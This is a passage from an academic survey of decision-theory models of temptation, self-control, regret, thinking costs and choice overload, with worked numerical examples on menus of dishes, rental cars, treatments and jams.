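Every model in this section so far keeps the independence axiom, so a dieter with a given craving maximizes the same utility whatever is on the menu. If she would refuse a small piece of cake when it is the only dessert, she would also refuse it when a large piece is on the menu too.

Noor and Takeoka doubt this. Their dieter chooses no dessert from {no dessert, small cake}, but takes the small cake when a large one is available too. They give two explanations in two papers. In Noor and Takeoka (2010), *Uphill self-control*, each further step away from temptation is harder than the last. The cost of choosing x from the menu A is

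φ([the highest v in A] − v(x))

where φ is increasing and convex, meaning that it gets steeper as the gap widens. In Noor and Takeoka (2015), *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, the sight of a strong temptation weakens the dieter's resistance to everything. The gap then enters the cost in proportion, but the model multiplies it by ψ([the highest v in A]), where ψ rises with the strongest temptation on the menu.

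A numerical example from Lipman and Pesendorfer works for both:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| No dessert | 10 | 0 |
| Small cake | 5 | 2 |
| Large cake | −4 | 4 |

We can represent the first explanation with a cost equal to the square of the gap, and the second with a cost equal to the gap times the highest v on the menu. The next table compares these with Gul and Pesendorfer's cost, which is the gap itself.

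| Menu | Gap | Gap squared | Gap × highest v |
|---|---|---|---|
| {no dessert, small} | No dessert, 8 | No dessert, 6 | No dessert, 6 |
| {no dessert, large} | No dessert, 6 | Large, −4 | Large, −4 |
| {no dessert, small, large} | No dessert, 6 | Small, 1 | Small, −3 |

With Gul and Pesendorfer's cost, the large cake makes lunch less pleasant but doesn't change the order. With either of the other costs, going without dessert would cost 16 once the large cake is available, and the small cake becomes the best compromise. The dieter then ranks {no dessert, small} above {small}, and the menu of all three options above {no dessert, large}. This is the same pattern as in the yogurt example, but it arises without any uncertainty about cravings.

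The two accounts of the pattern differ on other menu comparisons. Under both of Noor and Takeoka's costs, the dieter is indifferent between {small, large} and the menu with all three options, because she would take the small cake from either. The yogurt dieter strictly prefers the full menu to {yogurt, ice cream}, because she would eat the broccoli on calm days.

Independence fails here because halving the chance of cake more than halves the cost of refusing it. With squared costs, {no dessert} is worth 10 and {no dessert, small} is worth 6, so independence implies that an even mixture of the two menus is worth 8. The mixed menu offers a choice between no dessert and a half chance of a small cake. These options differ in temptation by only 1, so choosing no dessert costs 1 and the menu is worth 9. If a coin decided between the two original menus before she chose, she would have to refuse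 a certain small cake half the time, at a cost of 4. Her average cost would then be 2, which gives the value of 8.

Noor and Takeoka keep set betweenness in both papers, so the preferences of the first dieter, who finds two snacks worse than one, contradict both models. They keep independence only for singleton menus and for which options tempt which. They also add an axiom called temptation aversion. If the dieter can resist the large cake, at some cost, then replacing it with something less tempting must not make her worse off. She would violate this axiom if she preferred {no dessert, large cake} to {no dessert, small cake} although she could resist the large one, perhaps because she finds it grotesque.

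Mixed menus can also distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the large cake is the strongest temptation on two menus and the dieter resists it on both, with a gap of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. If the cost of resisting is the square of the gap, her costs are 1 and 9, which average 5. If she makes the corresponding choice from an even mixture of the menus, the gap is 2 and the cost is 4, so the mixture is worth more than the average of the two menus. In the later model it is worth exactly the average, because the strongest temptation is equally strong on all three menus.

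A test in the other direction would give every order on a menu a half chance of being replaced by some fixed dish. The gaps in temptation between orders are the same whether that dish is plain bread or a tempting pudding, so with convex costs resisting should be equally hard in both cases. In the later model, it should be harder with the pudding. A dieter who found it harder with the bread would fit neither model.

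These models also explain some well-known puzzles about choice under risk. In a version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with all the probabilities divided by four, so the switch violates expected utility theory.

Suppose that a person's commitment ranking goes by expected money, but certainty tempts her. Let v be 100 for $3,000 and 120 for $4,000, and use the cost from the later model. In the first pair, the gamble is better by $200 in expected money and less tempting by 100 − 96 = 4. The model multiplies this difference by the strongest temptation on the menu, which is 100, so resisting costs 400. This exceeds the gain of 200, and she takes the sure thing. In the second pair, the gamble is better by $50 and less tempting by 1. The strongest temptation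 is 25, so resisting costs 25, which is less than the gain of 50, and she gambles.

Noor and Takeoka also cite an experiment by John List on giving. Each subject started with $10 and could give up to $5 of it to someone who had $5. The average gift was $1. List then let subjects take $1 from the other person instead, and giving fell to an average of zero, although few people took the dollar. If people think they should share but are tempted to be selfish, the option of taking works like the large cake. The experiment is suggestive evidence at best, since the new option may also have changed what subjects thought the experimenter considered fair.

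### The other self and its supply of willpower

Fudenberg and Levine reached convex costs through a different model, the dual-self model, in which a person has a patient long-run self and a succession of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can intervene in a short-run self's choice, but at a cost. The model is formally a game, but its outcome is the same as if a single agent maximized her utility minus a cost of self-control.

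With a linear cost, both examples from Dekel and colleagues refute the model, just as they refute Gul and Pesendorfer's. A linear cost can't explain why people give in more easily when their minds are busy, but a convex one can. Suppose the dieter has to remember a long number at lunch, which already takes 1 unit of effort, and the cost is the square of her total effort. Refusing the small cake raises her total effort from 1 to 3, so it costs 9 − 1 = 8. With a clear head, it would cost 4. Refusing is worth 5 to her, so she eats the cake only when she has the number to remember. A convex cost allows the compromise dessert, but if only the strongest temptation counts, two snacks that are jointly worse than either alone would still refute the model.

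Part of the case for convex costs comes from psychological research that treats self-control as a limited resource. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, take that idea literally. This is the willpower model that Dean mentions, in which the agent takes the best option within her reach. With a stock of willpower w, she can reach x if

[the highest v in A] − v(x) ≤ w

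One can think of this as an extreme convex cost, zero up to w and infinite beyond it. With enough willpower she is an ordinary agent, and with none she always takes the most tempting option, as in the Strotz case.

In their example, a customer picks up a rental car. Her commitment ranking puts an economy car first, then a mid-size one, then a luxury one, with v values of 0, 2 and 4 respectively.

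| Cars available | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, mid-size | Mid-size | Economy | Economy |
| Economy, mid-size, luxury | Luxury | Mid-size | Economy |

The customer with w = 3 takes the economy car until she sees the luxury one, and then compromises.

Masatlioglu and colleagues use the customer's advance ranking of single cars and her later choices, rather than her ranking of menus. One of their axioms is that removing a car she ranked above the one she chose never changes her choice. In their model, she passes up such a car only because she lacks the willpower to choose it, so it can't be the strongest temptation. Suppose she ranks the economy car above the mid-size one but takes the mid-size car when all three are available. If she then takes the luxury car when the economy car is removed, the model is wrong about her.

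If she also forecasts her choices correctly and cares only about which car she gets, the model implies that a menu of two cars is exactly as good as one of them alone. Ranking {economy, mid-size} strictly between {economy} and {mid-size} would refute the model, because resisting is either effortless or impossible in it. With w = 3 she is indifferent between {economy} and {economy, mid-size}, but adding the mid-size car to {economy, luxury} makes her better off. The second axiom of Dekel and colleagues does not allow that combination, so their general form excludes her, even though she seems a good example of someone who chooses badly only because of temptation.

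A rental company can profit from such customers if they do not know that their willpower is limited. Masatlioglu and colleagues find that a monopolist's best contract often has three options. The customer signs up expecting to take the basic car, and neither she nor the company expects her to take the luxury one. At the counter, the luxury car tempts her so much that she lacks the willpower to choose the basic one, and she pays too much for the mid-range car.

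## Regret, thinking costs and choice overload as reasons to prefer smaller menus

A diner may want a shorter menu even if nothing on the longer one tempts her. She may fear learning later that she should have ordered something else, or she may not want to spend her lunch hour comparing forty dishes. In either case she will pay to have fewer options, and someone who sees only which restaurants she books could wrongly conclude that she is trying to avoid temptation.

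### Finding out too late

Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, gives axioms for a diner like the one who had to order before she knew whether she would arrive warm or cold, and might regret her order later. Sarver calls the main axiom dominance:

if {p} ≽ {q} and p is on menu A, then A ≽ A ∪ {q}

She will order p ahead of q anyway, so adding q can't do her any good. It can do harm if there is some mood in which q would have been the best thing on the menu. Add independence, a complete and transitive ranking, and the stronger continuity condition from the 2007 corrigendum, and the value of a menu (with finitely many moods s) must be

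V(A) = max over p in A of Σ μ(s) × {u(p, s) − K × [the highest u(q, s) in A − u(p, s)]}

As before, μ(s) is the probability of s, and K ≥ 0 is her regret for each unit by which her dish falls short of the best one in hindsight.

In Sarver's example the dishes are beef and chicken, and two moods are equally likely:

| | Mood 1 | Mood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 |

A diner with only one dish to choose from has no order to regret, so {beef} is worth 3 and {chicken} is worth 2.5. If she orders beef when both are available, she gets 2 units less than chicken would have given her in mood 2, so her expected payoff is 3 − K. If she orders chicken, she gets 3 units less than beef would have given her in mood 1, so her expected payoff is 2.5 − 1.5K. She therefore orders beef, and {beef, chicken} is worth 3 − K.

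If K is between 0 and 0.5, she ranks the pair between the two single dishes, like a dieter who expects to resist a burger. If K is above 0.5, she ranks the pair below either dish alone. She would rather be stuck with chicken, the dish she likes less, than choose between chicken and beef. Set betweenness rules out that ranking, so Gul and Pesendorfer's model cannot explain it.

Whatever K is, she orders the beef. The best dish in hindsight depends on the menu and her mood, but not on her order, so the order with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret. She always chooses what she would have committed to, so nothing tempts her in the sense of the previous sections. In older theories of regret, by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, regret distorts people's choices. In Sarver's model, it affects the diner's choice of restaurant but not her order from a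 given menu.

The proof starts from the sum of positive and negative states that the other axioms guarantee. Suppose a positive state ranked lotteries differently from the commitment ranking. Then there would be a menu and an extra lottery that beats every lottery in the menu in that state and in no other, but is no better to commit to than some lottery already in the menu. Adding that lottery would improve the menu, which dominance rules out. So there is at most one positive state, and it agrees with the commitment ranking.

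Her ranking alone does not determine K. Suppose a second diner has settled tastes half the time, valuing beef at 3 and chicken at 2.5, and is otherwise equally likely to be in mood 1 or mood 2. She is half as likely as the first diner to regret ordering beef. If her K is twice as large, they rank every menu the same way, so an observer can't tell from the ranking whether a diner is fairly sure of her tastes and hates being wrong, or is less sure and minds being wrong less.

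A diner who books a restaurant that serves only beef may regret the booking if she turns out to want chicken, as Sarver accepts. If regret about the booking has strength K₀ and regret about the order has strength K₁, her bookings will look like those of someone who regrets only orders, with strength K = K₁/(1 + K₀). When both strengths are 1, K appears to be 0.5. The model therefore measures her regret about orders relative to her regret about bookings. Similarly, a dieter who already feels some of the lunchtime craving while booking will seem less tempted than she is.

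### Regret that looks like temptation

What Sarver's diner orders can be used to separate regret from temptation because K, the strength of her regret, is the same in every mood. This method can fail if some moods bring more regret than others, because she may then order a dish she would not have committed to in order to avoid the worst regret.

The dieter from Gul and Pesendorfer's model, with commitment utilities of 4, 2 and 1, can be redescribed this way. Suppose that nothing tempts her, and that she is equally likely to be in either of these moods:

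| | Mood without regret (K = 0) | Mood with regret (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8 | 0 |
| Fish | 2 | 2 |
| Burger | −6 | 8 |

The averages are still 4, 2 and 1. From {salad, fish} she orders salad and regrets it by 2 units half the time, so the menu is worth 3. From {salad, burger}, salad would bring 8 units of regret half the time, reducing its average value to 0, so she orders the burger and gets 1. The menu values and her orders are the same as before.

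Sarver proves that a menu ranking fits the model with several simultaneous temptations and no uncertainty exactly when it fits a model of regret whose strength depends on the mood, and that matching versions of the two models predict the same later choices. Sarver doesn't infer that dieters are really regretful. Describing the dieter this way is strained, because she would have to be sorry to have missed a burger but never sorry to have missed a salad. But that is a judgment about what people are like, and data on bookings and lunches could not establish it.

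### Judged by oneself or by others

People also feel bad about choices they knew were wrong when they made them. In Kopylov (2012), in *Perfectionism and Choice*, the agent cares about the best option she could have chosen, whether or not she chooses it. Pennesi (2016), in *When perfectionism becomes willpower*, gives the formula as

V(A) = max(u + v) − max v + k × max u

with k above −1. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with one more term, which depends only on the menu. The later choice still maximizes u + v, so the dieter eats the burger from {salad, burger} whatever k is:

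| k | {salad} | {burger} | {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With a positive k, she will pay to have a salad on the menu even though she won't eat it. Kopylov has in mind people who pay for gym memberships they don't use. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier had found that many gym members buy a monthly pass even though they go so rarely that paying per visit would be cheaper. The usual explanation is that they overestimate how often they will go, but a perfectionist may know that she won't go and still like being someone who could.

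With a negative k, the unused salad makes the burger worse, and she ranks the pair below either dish alone, which is the guilt ranking. This ranking also fits the people Kopylov describes who avoid important tasks because they fear how they will judge their own performance. She can also feel guilt without yielding. If the burger's v were only 2.8, the dieter with k = −0.2 would refuse it because yielding would be even more unpleasant than resisting, and {salad, burger} would be worth 0.4, still less than {burger}.

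Kopylov's axiom is a restricted form of set betweenness. It applies only to two menus that share the same best option p by the commitment ranking:

if A ≽ B, then {p} ≽ A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

{salad} and {burger} have no best option in common, so the axiom leaves her free to dislike their combination.

In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, shame requires an audience. The agent picks her menu in private, but another person sees what she picks from it, and she loses utility when her choice falls short of the fairest one available. A selfish person may therefore pay to avoid being asked to share, as in the experiment where subjects took $9 and left. Unlike guilt, this kind of shame can't make a pair of options worse than either option alone, because she can always take the fair option and feel no shame. One way to test the model is to remove the audience. Dana, Cain and Dawes did this in another version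 of their experiment, where the stranger would not learn where any money came from, and almost nobody paid to leave.

An audience can also judge a choice by information that the chooser didn't have. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, consider a physician who gets a diagnostic report, uses some clinical judgment that she couldn't fully document, and treats the patient. Later everybody knows what was wrong with the patient, and someone asks why she didn't use the treatment that would have worked best. The value of her menu of treatments is

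V(A) = [expected result with her information] − K × [expected result with perfect hindsight − expected result with her information]

In their example, patients are equally likely to be of two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established treatment | 10 | 1 |
| Standard treatment | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental treatment | 14 | −2.5 |

A favourable report raises the probability of type 1 to 0.6, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.4. With only the first two treatments, she achieves 6 on average and perfect hindsight would give 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. Adding the experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5 and the hindsight average to 10, so the larger menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is above ⅓, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment available, although her patients would do better with it.

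She would still welcome some new treatments. Suppose a fourth one is worth 8 to type 1 patients and 5 to type 2. Something in the guideline is better for each type, so nobody could blame her for not using the new treatment. Adding it to the guideline's two treatments also raises her average result to 6.5, because it is a good choice when she can't be sure of the patient's type. The menu is then worth 6.5 − 1.5K, an improvement for any K. Under the axiom that Cheung and Wang call conservatism, if in every state something on the menu is at least as good as the new option, the larger menu is at least as good as the old one.

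Unlike Sarver's diner, this physician learns something before she chooses. Either guideline treatment alone is worth 5.5, so if K is below ¼ she wants both, and Sarver's dominance axiom fails. Her choice from a given menu is still the same whatever her K, as it is for Sarver's diner. Her ranking of menus determines only the least information and the smallest K that could explain it. An observer who also sees how often she picks each treatment can work out what information she has, and then K.

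Cheung and Wang use the model to compare ways of protecting doctors from lawsuits. Blanket immunity reduces the incentive to order defensive tests, which is consistent with evidence they cite from Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber. Protecting only doctors who follow a guideline may reduce excessive testing but make care too standardized.

### The effort of choosing

Ortoleva (2013), in *The price of flexibility*, models people who dislike the work of choosing, and calls this attitude thinking aversion. The working paper of the same title (Ortoleva 2008) gives the example of a customer comparing three phone companies. Company A offers three calling plans, B offers those plus three more, and C offers B's six plus 34 others. She prefers B to A because she is more likely to find a plan that suits her. She may also prefer B to C because she doesn't want to read through 40 plans.

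The value of a menu is the value of its content minus the expected cost of thinking about it. If three menus have contents worth 10, 14 and 16 and expected thinking costs of 1, 3 and 8, a person values the menus at 9, 11 and 8. An observer sees only these net values, not the content values and thinking costs behind them.

Ortoleva's solution is to make her do the thinking either way. She is told that a coin will decide between menus B and C, and she must name her plan from each before it lands. She is then offered slightly better odds of getting C. She still has the same two choices to think through, so if she welcomes the change, she must think C has the better content. If she nevertheless picks B over C when she can have either outright, she does so because of the thinking. A single option needs no thought, so the defining axiom requires that whenever she considers one better in content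 than a menu, she also prefers it overall.

The cost of thinking need not rise with the number of options. Adding the option of ten million dollars to a long wine list, for example, makes the choice easy. Ortoleva also gives conditions under which the cost splits into a cost of searching through the options, which rises with their number, and a cost of working out one's own tastes, which rises with how precisely one must know them to pick the best option.

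Thinking is also costly in Ergin and Sarver's model, but a larger menu is never worse. They consider the objection that someone might shorten a menu to keep herself from overanalysing it, and reply that she decides how much to think. If she faced C's forty plans, she could give B's six the same thought she would have given them at B and ignore the rest.

Ergin and Sarver's reply assumes that ignoring options takes no effort. At C's shop she would first have to find B's six plans among the forty, which is part of the work she wanted to avoid. The assumption is more plausible for a diner who has the short menu in her hand and is offered a second page. They also note that regret could make overanalysis a real danger, since someone who will regret a mistake can't just stop caring about the options she skipped. They leave a model with both regret and thinking costs to later work.

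### Too many jams

The best-known evidence that people dislike large menus comes from a tasting booth in a California grocery store, which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported on in 2000. The booth displayed either 6 or 24 jams. Of the shoppers who came to it, 30% bought a jam when there were 6 and only 3% when there were 24. Customers who chose from fewer options were also more satisfied with their choice.

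Sarver's model does not explain this. In his model, a diner who expects regret picks the same thing from a menu as a person without regrets, so a shopper who would buy a jam from the small display should also buy one from the large display. In *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, Buturak and Evren (2017) change one assumption, so that the shopper expects to regret a bad choice of jam but not the default of walking away.

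In their example she has never tried rose or hibiscus jam:

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 5 | 1 |
| Hibiscus | 1 | 5 |

The tastes are equally likely, K is 2, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop has only one of the jams, it is worth 3 to her and she buys it. If it has both, then whichever she buys, she has an even chance of being 4 units short and feeling 2 × 4 = 8 units of regret. Her expected regret is therefore 4 and her expected payoff is 3 − 4 = −1, so she buys nothing.

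This result depends on the default, buying nothing, causing no regret. If she also expected to regret going home without the jam she would have loved, buying nothing would be worth 0 − 2 × 5 = −10, and she would take a jam. It is plausible that people blame themselves less for doing nothing than for doing the wrong thing, but this is an assumption of the model.

The theory relies mainly on two axioms about choices rather than menu rankings. Under the first, a shopper who picks a jam from a large display would also pick it from any smaller display that includes it. Under the second, her choices among jams are consistent as long as she buys something. Limited attention could also explain why people leave large displays without buying, but it would allow a shopper to switch from rose to hibiscus in a bigger display because she overlooked the rose, which the second axiom rules out.

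Later research suggested that the jam result was an extreme case. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015 another meta-analysis, by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman, found a significant effect after accounting for study conditions. Overload depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of their preferences, and what they were trying to achieve.

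An average effect near zero is consistent with the models, because none of them predicts overload for everyone. Buturak and Evren's shopper would buy from the display of two jams if her K were below 1.5, and a shopper who already knew that she liked rose would have nothing to regret. Overload depends on uncertain preferences, as one would expect if either regret or the effort of working out one's tastes were behind it. The average does rule out the popular claim that shops generally sell more when they offer fewer options.

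Walking away from a display is also weaker evidence than choosing a smaller menu. A 2006 experiment by Maria Salgado, which Ortoleva describes, comes closer to offering that choice. Subjects had to choose from 50 lotteries, but could first ask a computer to replace them with 5 picked at random, which they would see only after agreeing. Of the subjects, 48% accepted, compared with 32% when the original set had 25 lotteries.

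People may prefer a short wine list because an expert chose it, but that reason doesn't apply to a random selection. Regret doesn't seem to be the reason either, since subjects behaved much the same whether or not they knew they would later learn which lottery had been best. The effort of choosing is therefore the most likely explanation, at least for a task as tedious as comparing fifty lotteries.

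### Reading the ranking and the order together

In the table, a is the dish the diner would rather commit to. "Regret" means regret of constant strength, because regret that varies with her mood can give the same results as temptation in the first two columns.

| Menu ranking | Later choice from {a, b} | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| {a} ≻ {a, b} ~ {b} | b | Overwhelming temptation |
| {a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {b} | a | Resistible temptation, mild regret or a small thinking cost |
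| {a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {b} | b | Perfectionism, or a wrong forecast of her own choice |
| {a} ≻ {b} ≻ {a, b} | a | Strong regret, a large thinking cost, guilt or competing temptations |
| {a} ≻ {b} ≻ {a, b} | b | Guilt or competing temptations |
| {a, b} ≻ {a} ≻ {b} | Depends on what she learns | Flexibility worth more than the thinking or scrutiny it brings |

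## What menu rankings alone cannot show, and what later choices add

A dieter who ranks {salad, fish} strictly between {salad} and {fish} may expect to refuse the fish with some effort, or to eat it some of the time. Dekel and Lipman showed that menu rankings alone do not always determine later choices. Most theorists of temptation worked only with these rankings and assumed they could deduce the choices from them.

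### The same bookings without any resistance

Their proof replaces the diner who resists with one who always eats whatever she craves most, but whose cravings vary in strength. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest

v(x) + A × u(x)

where A is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When A is high, her craving agrees more with her commitment ranking. In the morning she doesn't know A, so she values a menu by the average u of what she will eat.

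With the dieter's utilities, she has a u of 4 for salad and 2 for fish, and a v of 0 for salad and 1 for fish. From {salad, fish}, salad scores 4A and fish scores 1 + 2A. She eats the salad if A is above ½ and the fish if it is below, so the menu is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter, who always orders the salad and loses 1 unit to self-control, also values the menu at 3. From {salad, burger}, the burger scores 4 + A, which is always more than the salad's 4A, so both diners eat the burger and value the menu at 1.

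The two diners agree about every menu. Let M(A) be the highest score on a menu for a given A. As A increases, M rises at a rate given by the u of the dish she would pick. Averaging that u over all values of A from 0 to 1 gives M(1) − M(0), which is max(u + v) − max v, the self-control formula. On {salad, fish}, M rises from 1 to 4, at a rate of 2 for the first half and 4 for the second.

The method extends to diners who don't know what they will crave, because it applies to each possible craving separately. It also works for Noor and Takeoka's dieter, whose resistance weakens when a large cake is on the menu, if A varies over a narrower range on more tempting menus. She valued {no dessert, small cake} at 6 because refusing the cake took effort. A diner who never refuses what she craves would also value that menu at 6 if she ate the cake four times out of five.

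The self-control formula can't describe every diner who always yields to temptation. If she knows exactly how strong her craving will be, a small change in the menu can make its value jump, which never happens under the formula. Dekel and Lipman prove that always yielding and having self-control are interchangeable descriptions when her uncertainty about the strength of her cravings is smooth enough.

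There are also diners in between, who resist on some days and yield on others. Dekel and Lipman construct them by splitting the range of A into intervals and turning each one back into a self-control problem. With a split at ¼, for example, we get the diner in the middle row of this table:

| Diner | Eats the fish from {salad, fish} | Cost of refusing it | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists | Never | 1 | 3 |
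| Sometimes resists | One day in four | ⅔ | 3 |
| Never resists | One day in two | None | 3 |

All three diners rank every menu of salad, fish and burger the same way, as do infinitely many others. Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, gives another ranking that has more than one explanation. Two cravings could be equally likely, or one of them could occur two thirds of the time.

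Dekel and Lipman show that if the diner never resists temptation, her menu ranking determines the probability of each lunchtime ranking. An observer who is sure that she never resists could therefore predict from her bookings alone that she will eat the fish half the time.

### Watching the lunches

The diners in the table order fish at different rates, so an observer who sees both their bookings and their lunches can tell them apart. Lunches alone are generally not enough, because a diner who orders fish half the time could be yielding to temptation on those days and resisting it on the others, or could be not resisting at all.

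A general test for self-control costs compares a menu with a lottery that matches the diner's choices from it. A diner who never resists temptation cares about a menu only because of what she will eat from it. If she orders salad and fish equally often, she should be indifferent between {salad, fish} and the singleton menu {½ salad + ½ fish}, which gives her each dish with the same probability. A second diner also orders each dish half the time, but sometimes has to resist the fish. Salad is worth 4 to her and fish 2. On half of her days the fish's v is 1 unit above the salad's, and she refuses it. On the rest it is 3 units above, and she gives in. Her menu is worth ½ × (4 − 1) + ½ × 2 = 2.5, while the coin toss is worth 3, so she would give up half a unit to have a coin decide. Dekel and Lipman prove that whenever two such diners order alike and have the same commitment ranking, the one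 with self-control costs has the stronger desire for commitment.

Stovall suggests also observing a person at an extra date, when she has learned what will tempt her but can still choose among menus. Suppose our diners can wait until mid-morning to decide between {salad, fish} and the coin toss {½ salad + ½ fish}. The diner who always resists learns nothing by waiting, because every day is the same for her, and either menu is worth 3. The diner who sometimes resists would choose the coin toss on the one day in four when she expects to yield, and keep the full menu on the other days, when it is worth 3⅓. Being able to wait is therefore worth a quarter of a unit to her.

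A diner's ranking of menus reveals the probabilities of her cravings without anyone watching her eat. But it can't show whether she resists them, because a diner who never resists could rank menus the same way if she doesn't learn how strong her craving is until she sits down to lunch.

### When one lunchtime ranking is enough

Theorists who infer what a diner will order from the restaurant she books need an assumption that links the two choices. Lipman and Pesendorfer use the sophistication axiom, which says that adding a dish can improve a menu only if the diner will order it. Adding salad to {fish} raises the menu's value from 2 to 3, so she must prefer salad to fish at lunchtime.

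The axiom doesn't directly settle the choice between salad and burger, because adding a burger to {salad} makes the menu worse and adding salad to {burger} changes nothing. But suppose there is also a double burger with a u of 0 and a v of 4.5. The menu {salad, double burger} is worth 0, and adding the ordinary burger raises it to 0.5. The axiom then implies that she prefers the ordinary burger to the salad at lunchtime.

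Lipman and Pesendorfer show that comparisons like these fully determine her lunchtime choices. If her menu ranking fits the self-control formula, she must maximize u + v. If it fits the Strotz case, she must maximize v and break ties using u. The theorem doesn't cover people who never gain from an added option, because the axiom then places no restriction on their choices.

Gul and Pesendorfer had reached the same conclusion using a ranking of pairs, each consisting of a menu and a choice from it. They assumed that the option ranked worst in the commitment ranking tempts nobody. They also needed to assume independence, because without it a person could pick salad over fish from one menu and fish over salad from another.

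These theorems assume that the diner has a single, stable ranking of dishes at lunchtime, so they don't contradict Dekel and Lipman. The diner who eats fish when A is low and salad when it is high has no such ranking. If an observer sees her order both dishes from {salad, fish} on different days, the assumption is false unless she is indifferent between them.

In 2011 Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no study that had tried to document self-control by finding people who want a smaller menu but would choose the same item from the larger one. Toussaert later did so by asking people what they expected to choose. People can also lack sophistication, meaning that they misjudge their own later choices, and describing their behavior requires different models.

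### How often and how much

Ahn and Sarver replace the single lunchtime ranking with choice frequencies. They study people who want flexibility because they are unsure of their future tastes, and they use two axioms to relate menu rankings to these frequencies. The first, a weaker form of sophistication, requires that if adding p improves a menu, the agent sometimes chooses p from the enlarged menu. The second is roughly the converse, that if she sometimes chooses p, adding it must have improved the menu.

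The converse needs an exception for ties. A diner who can't tell two brands of cola apart may pick either, but she loses nothing if one is removed. Ahn and Sarver therefore apply the second axiom only if she would still sometimes choose p after any sufficiently small change to p or to the rest of the menu. She would never choose a cola that had become slightly worse than the other, so the axiom doesn't apply to ties.

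If a person satisfies both axioms, one list of tastes explains both her bookings and her orders. Together, these data determine the probability and strength of each taste, which a menu ranking alone cannot do. For example, the burger added 3 to the value of the menu for the diner who might arrive cold. If she orders the burger from {salad, burger} at one lunch in five, the craving has a probability of one fifth, and the burger must be worth 3 ÷ ⅕ = 15 to her when she craves it. If she orders it at half of her lunches, it is worth 3 ÷ ½ = 6.

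Violations of the axioms can also show how people mispredict their tastes. Someone who pays to have salad on the menu but always orders steak expected a taste that she turned out not to have. The opposite error is failing to foresee a taste, as when someone keeps ordering a dish that she saw no point in adding. Ahn and Sarver's method can therefore partly test whether people correctly foresee their tastes when they choose a menu.

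The assumption that a diner forecasts her tastes correctly is only partly testable, because the axioms concern which tastes she foresees, not how likely she thinks they are. Suppose she expects to want a burger half the time and values it at 6 when she does, but actually wants one at only one lunch in five. Both axioms still hold. An observer who takes the observed frequency as her forecast will conclude that she values the burger at 15 when she wants it, and cannot detect the mistake from her bookings or lunches.

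Ahn and Sarver assume monotonicity, which excludes anyone who wants options removed. Cheung and Wang extend the approach to one such case, the physician who fears hindsight. Suppose her K, the strength of that fear, is 0.2, and she has only the diagnostic report. She ranks all menus exactly as a colleague does whose K is 1.4 but who can tell the patient's type for certain half the time. The colleague's better decisions offset her greater fear.

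The two physicians' choices differ once the menu includes the treatment that is fairly good for both types of patient, alongside the established and standard ones. The first physician always uses it, because the report never makes her sure enough to choose another. The second uses it only when unsure, and otherwise picks the best treatment for the patient's type.

### When the booking is tempting too

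All these methods start from a menu ranking that the agent forms before temptation sets in. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, questions whether anyone can observe such a ranking. Noor agrees that a dieter who expects to be tempted at lunch has a reason to book the salad bar, but the dieter will act on it only if nothing tempts her while she is booking. The thought of a burger at lunch might well tempt her that morning, and she could then book the burger restaurant while knowing that she ought to book the salad bar. Her refusal to commit might itself result from temptation, so it would not show that she is free of it.

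Noor's real-world example is addiction. Disulfiram, for alcoholics, and naltrexone, for people addicted to heroin or morphine, both work as commitments to abstain. They have had limited success, mainly because patients who say they want the treatment stop taking the drugs. These patients may be tempted today by the chance of using again tomorrow.

In Noor's model, the temptation of a future menu is that of its most tempting item, discounted for the delay. Someone who is tempted while choosing a menu for the next period ranks menus by

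U(A) + θ × [the highest v in A]

where U(A) is the value she would give the menu if nothing tempted her now, and θ is between 0 and 1. Let the dieter book a day ahead, with a θ of 0.8. Then {salad} is worth 4, {salad, fish} is worth 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 and {salad, burger} is worth 1 + 3.2 = 4.2. She would still pay to avoid the fish, which she would refuse anyway, but she chooses the restaurant with the burger, which she will eat.

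Temptation at the time of booking can only push the dieter towards the larger menu, because adding a dish can't lower the highest v on it. If she still chooses {salad} over {salad, burger}, she would also have chosen it with a clear head. Bookings can therefore still provide evidence of temptation, but counting the people who commit may miss many who are tempted.

Noor proposes looking at choices about distant dates instead. In a well-known pattern, people prefer $20 now to $30 in a month, but $30 in two months to $20 in one. Noor infers that a temptation is easier to resist when it is further away. An observer could therefore ask people to choose between options further and further in the future, and take the ranking their choices approach as the one undistorted by temptation.

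For the dieter, every day of delay multiplies the weight of temptation by 0.8. Asked to commit to a single dish, she gives the three dishes these scores:

| Lunch is | Salad | Fish | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tomorrow | 4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| In two days | 4 | 2.64 | 3.56 |
| In five days | 4 | 2.33 | 2.31 |

With two days' notice she chooses salad over the burger, and with five days' notice her ranking matches her commitment ranking, as it always does in Noor's model if the delay is long enough. The method allows some temptation in every choice and relies on temptation fading with delay, so it doesn't require a morning without temptation.

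### Other reasons for choosing differently at a distance

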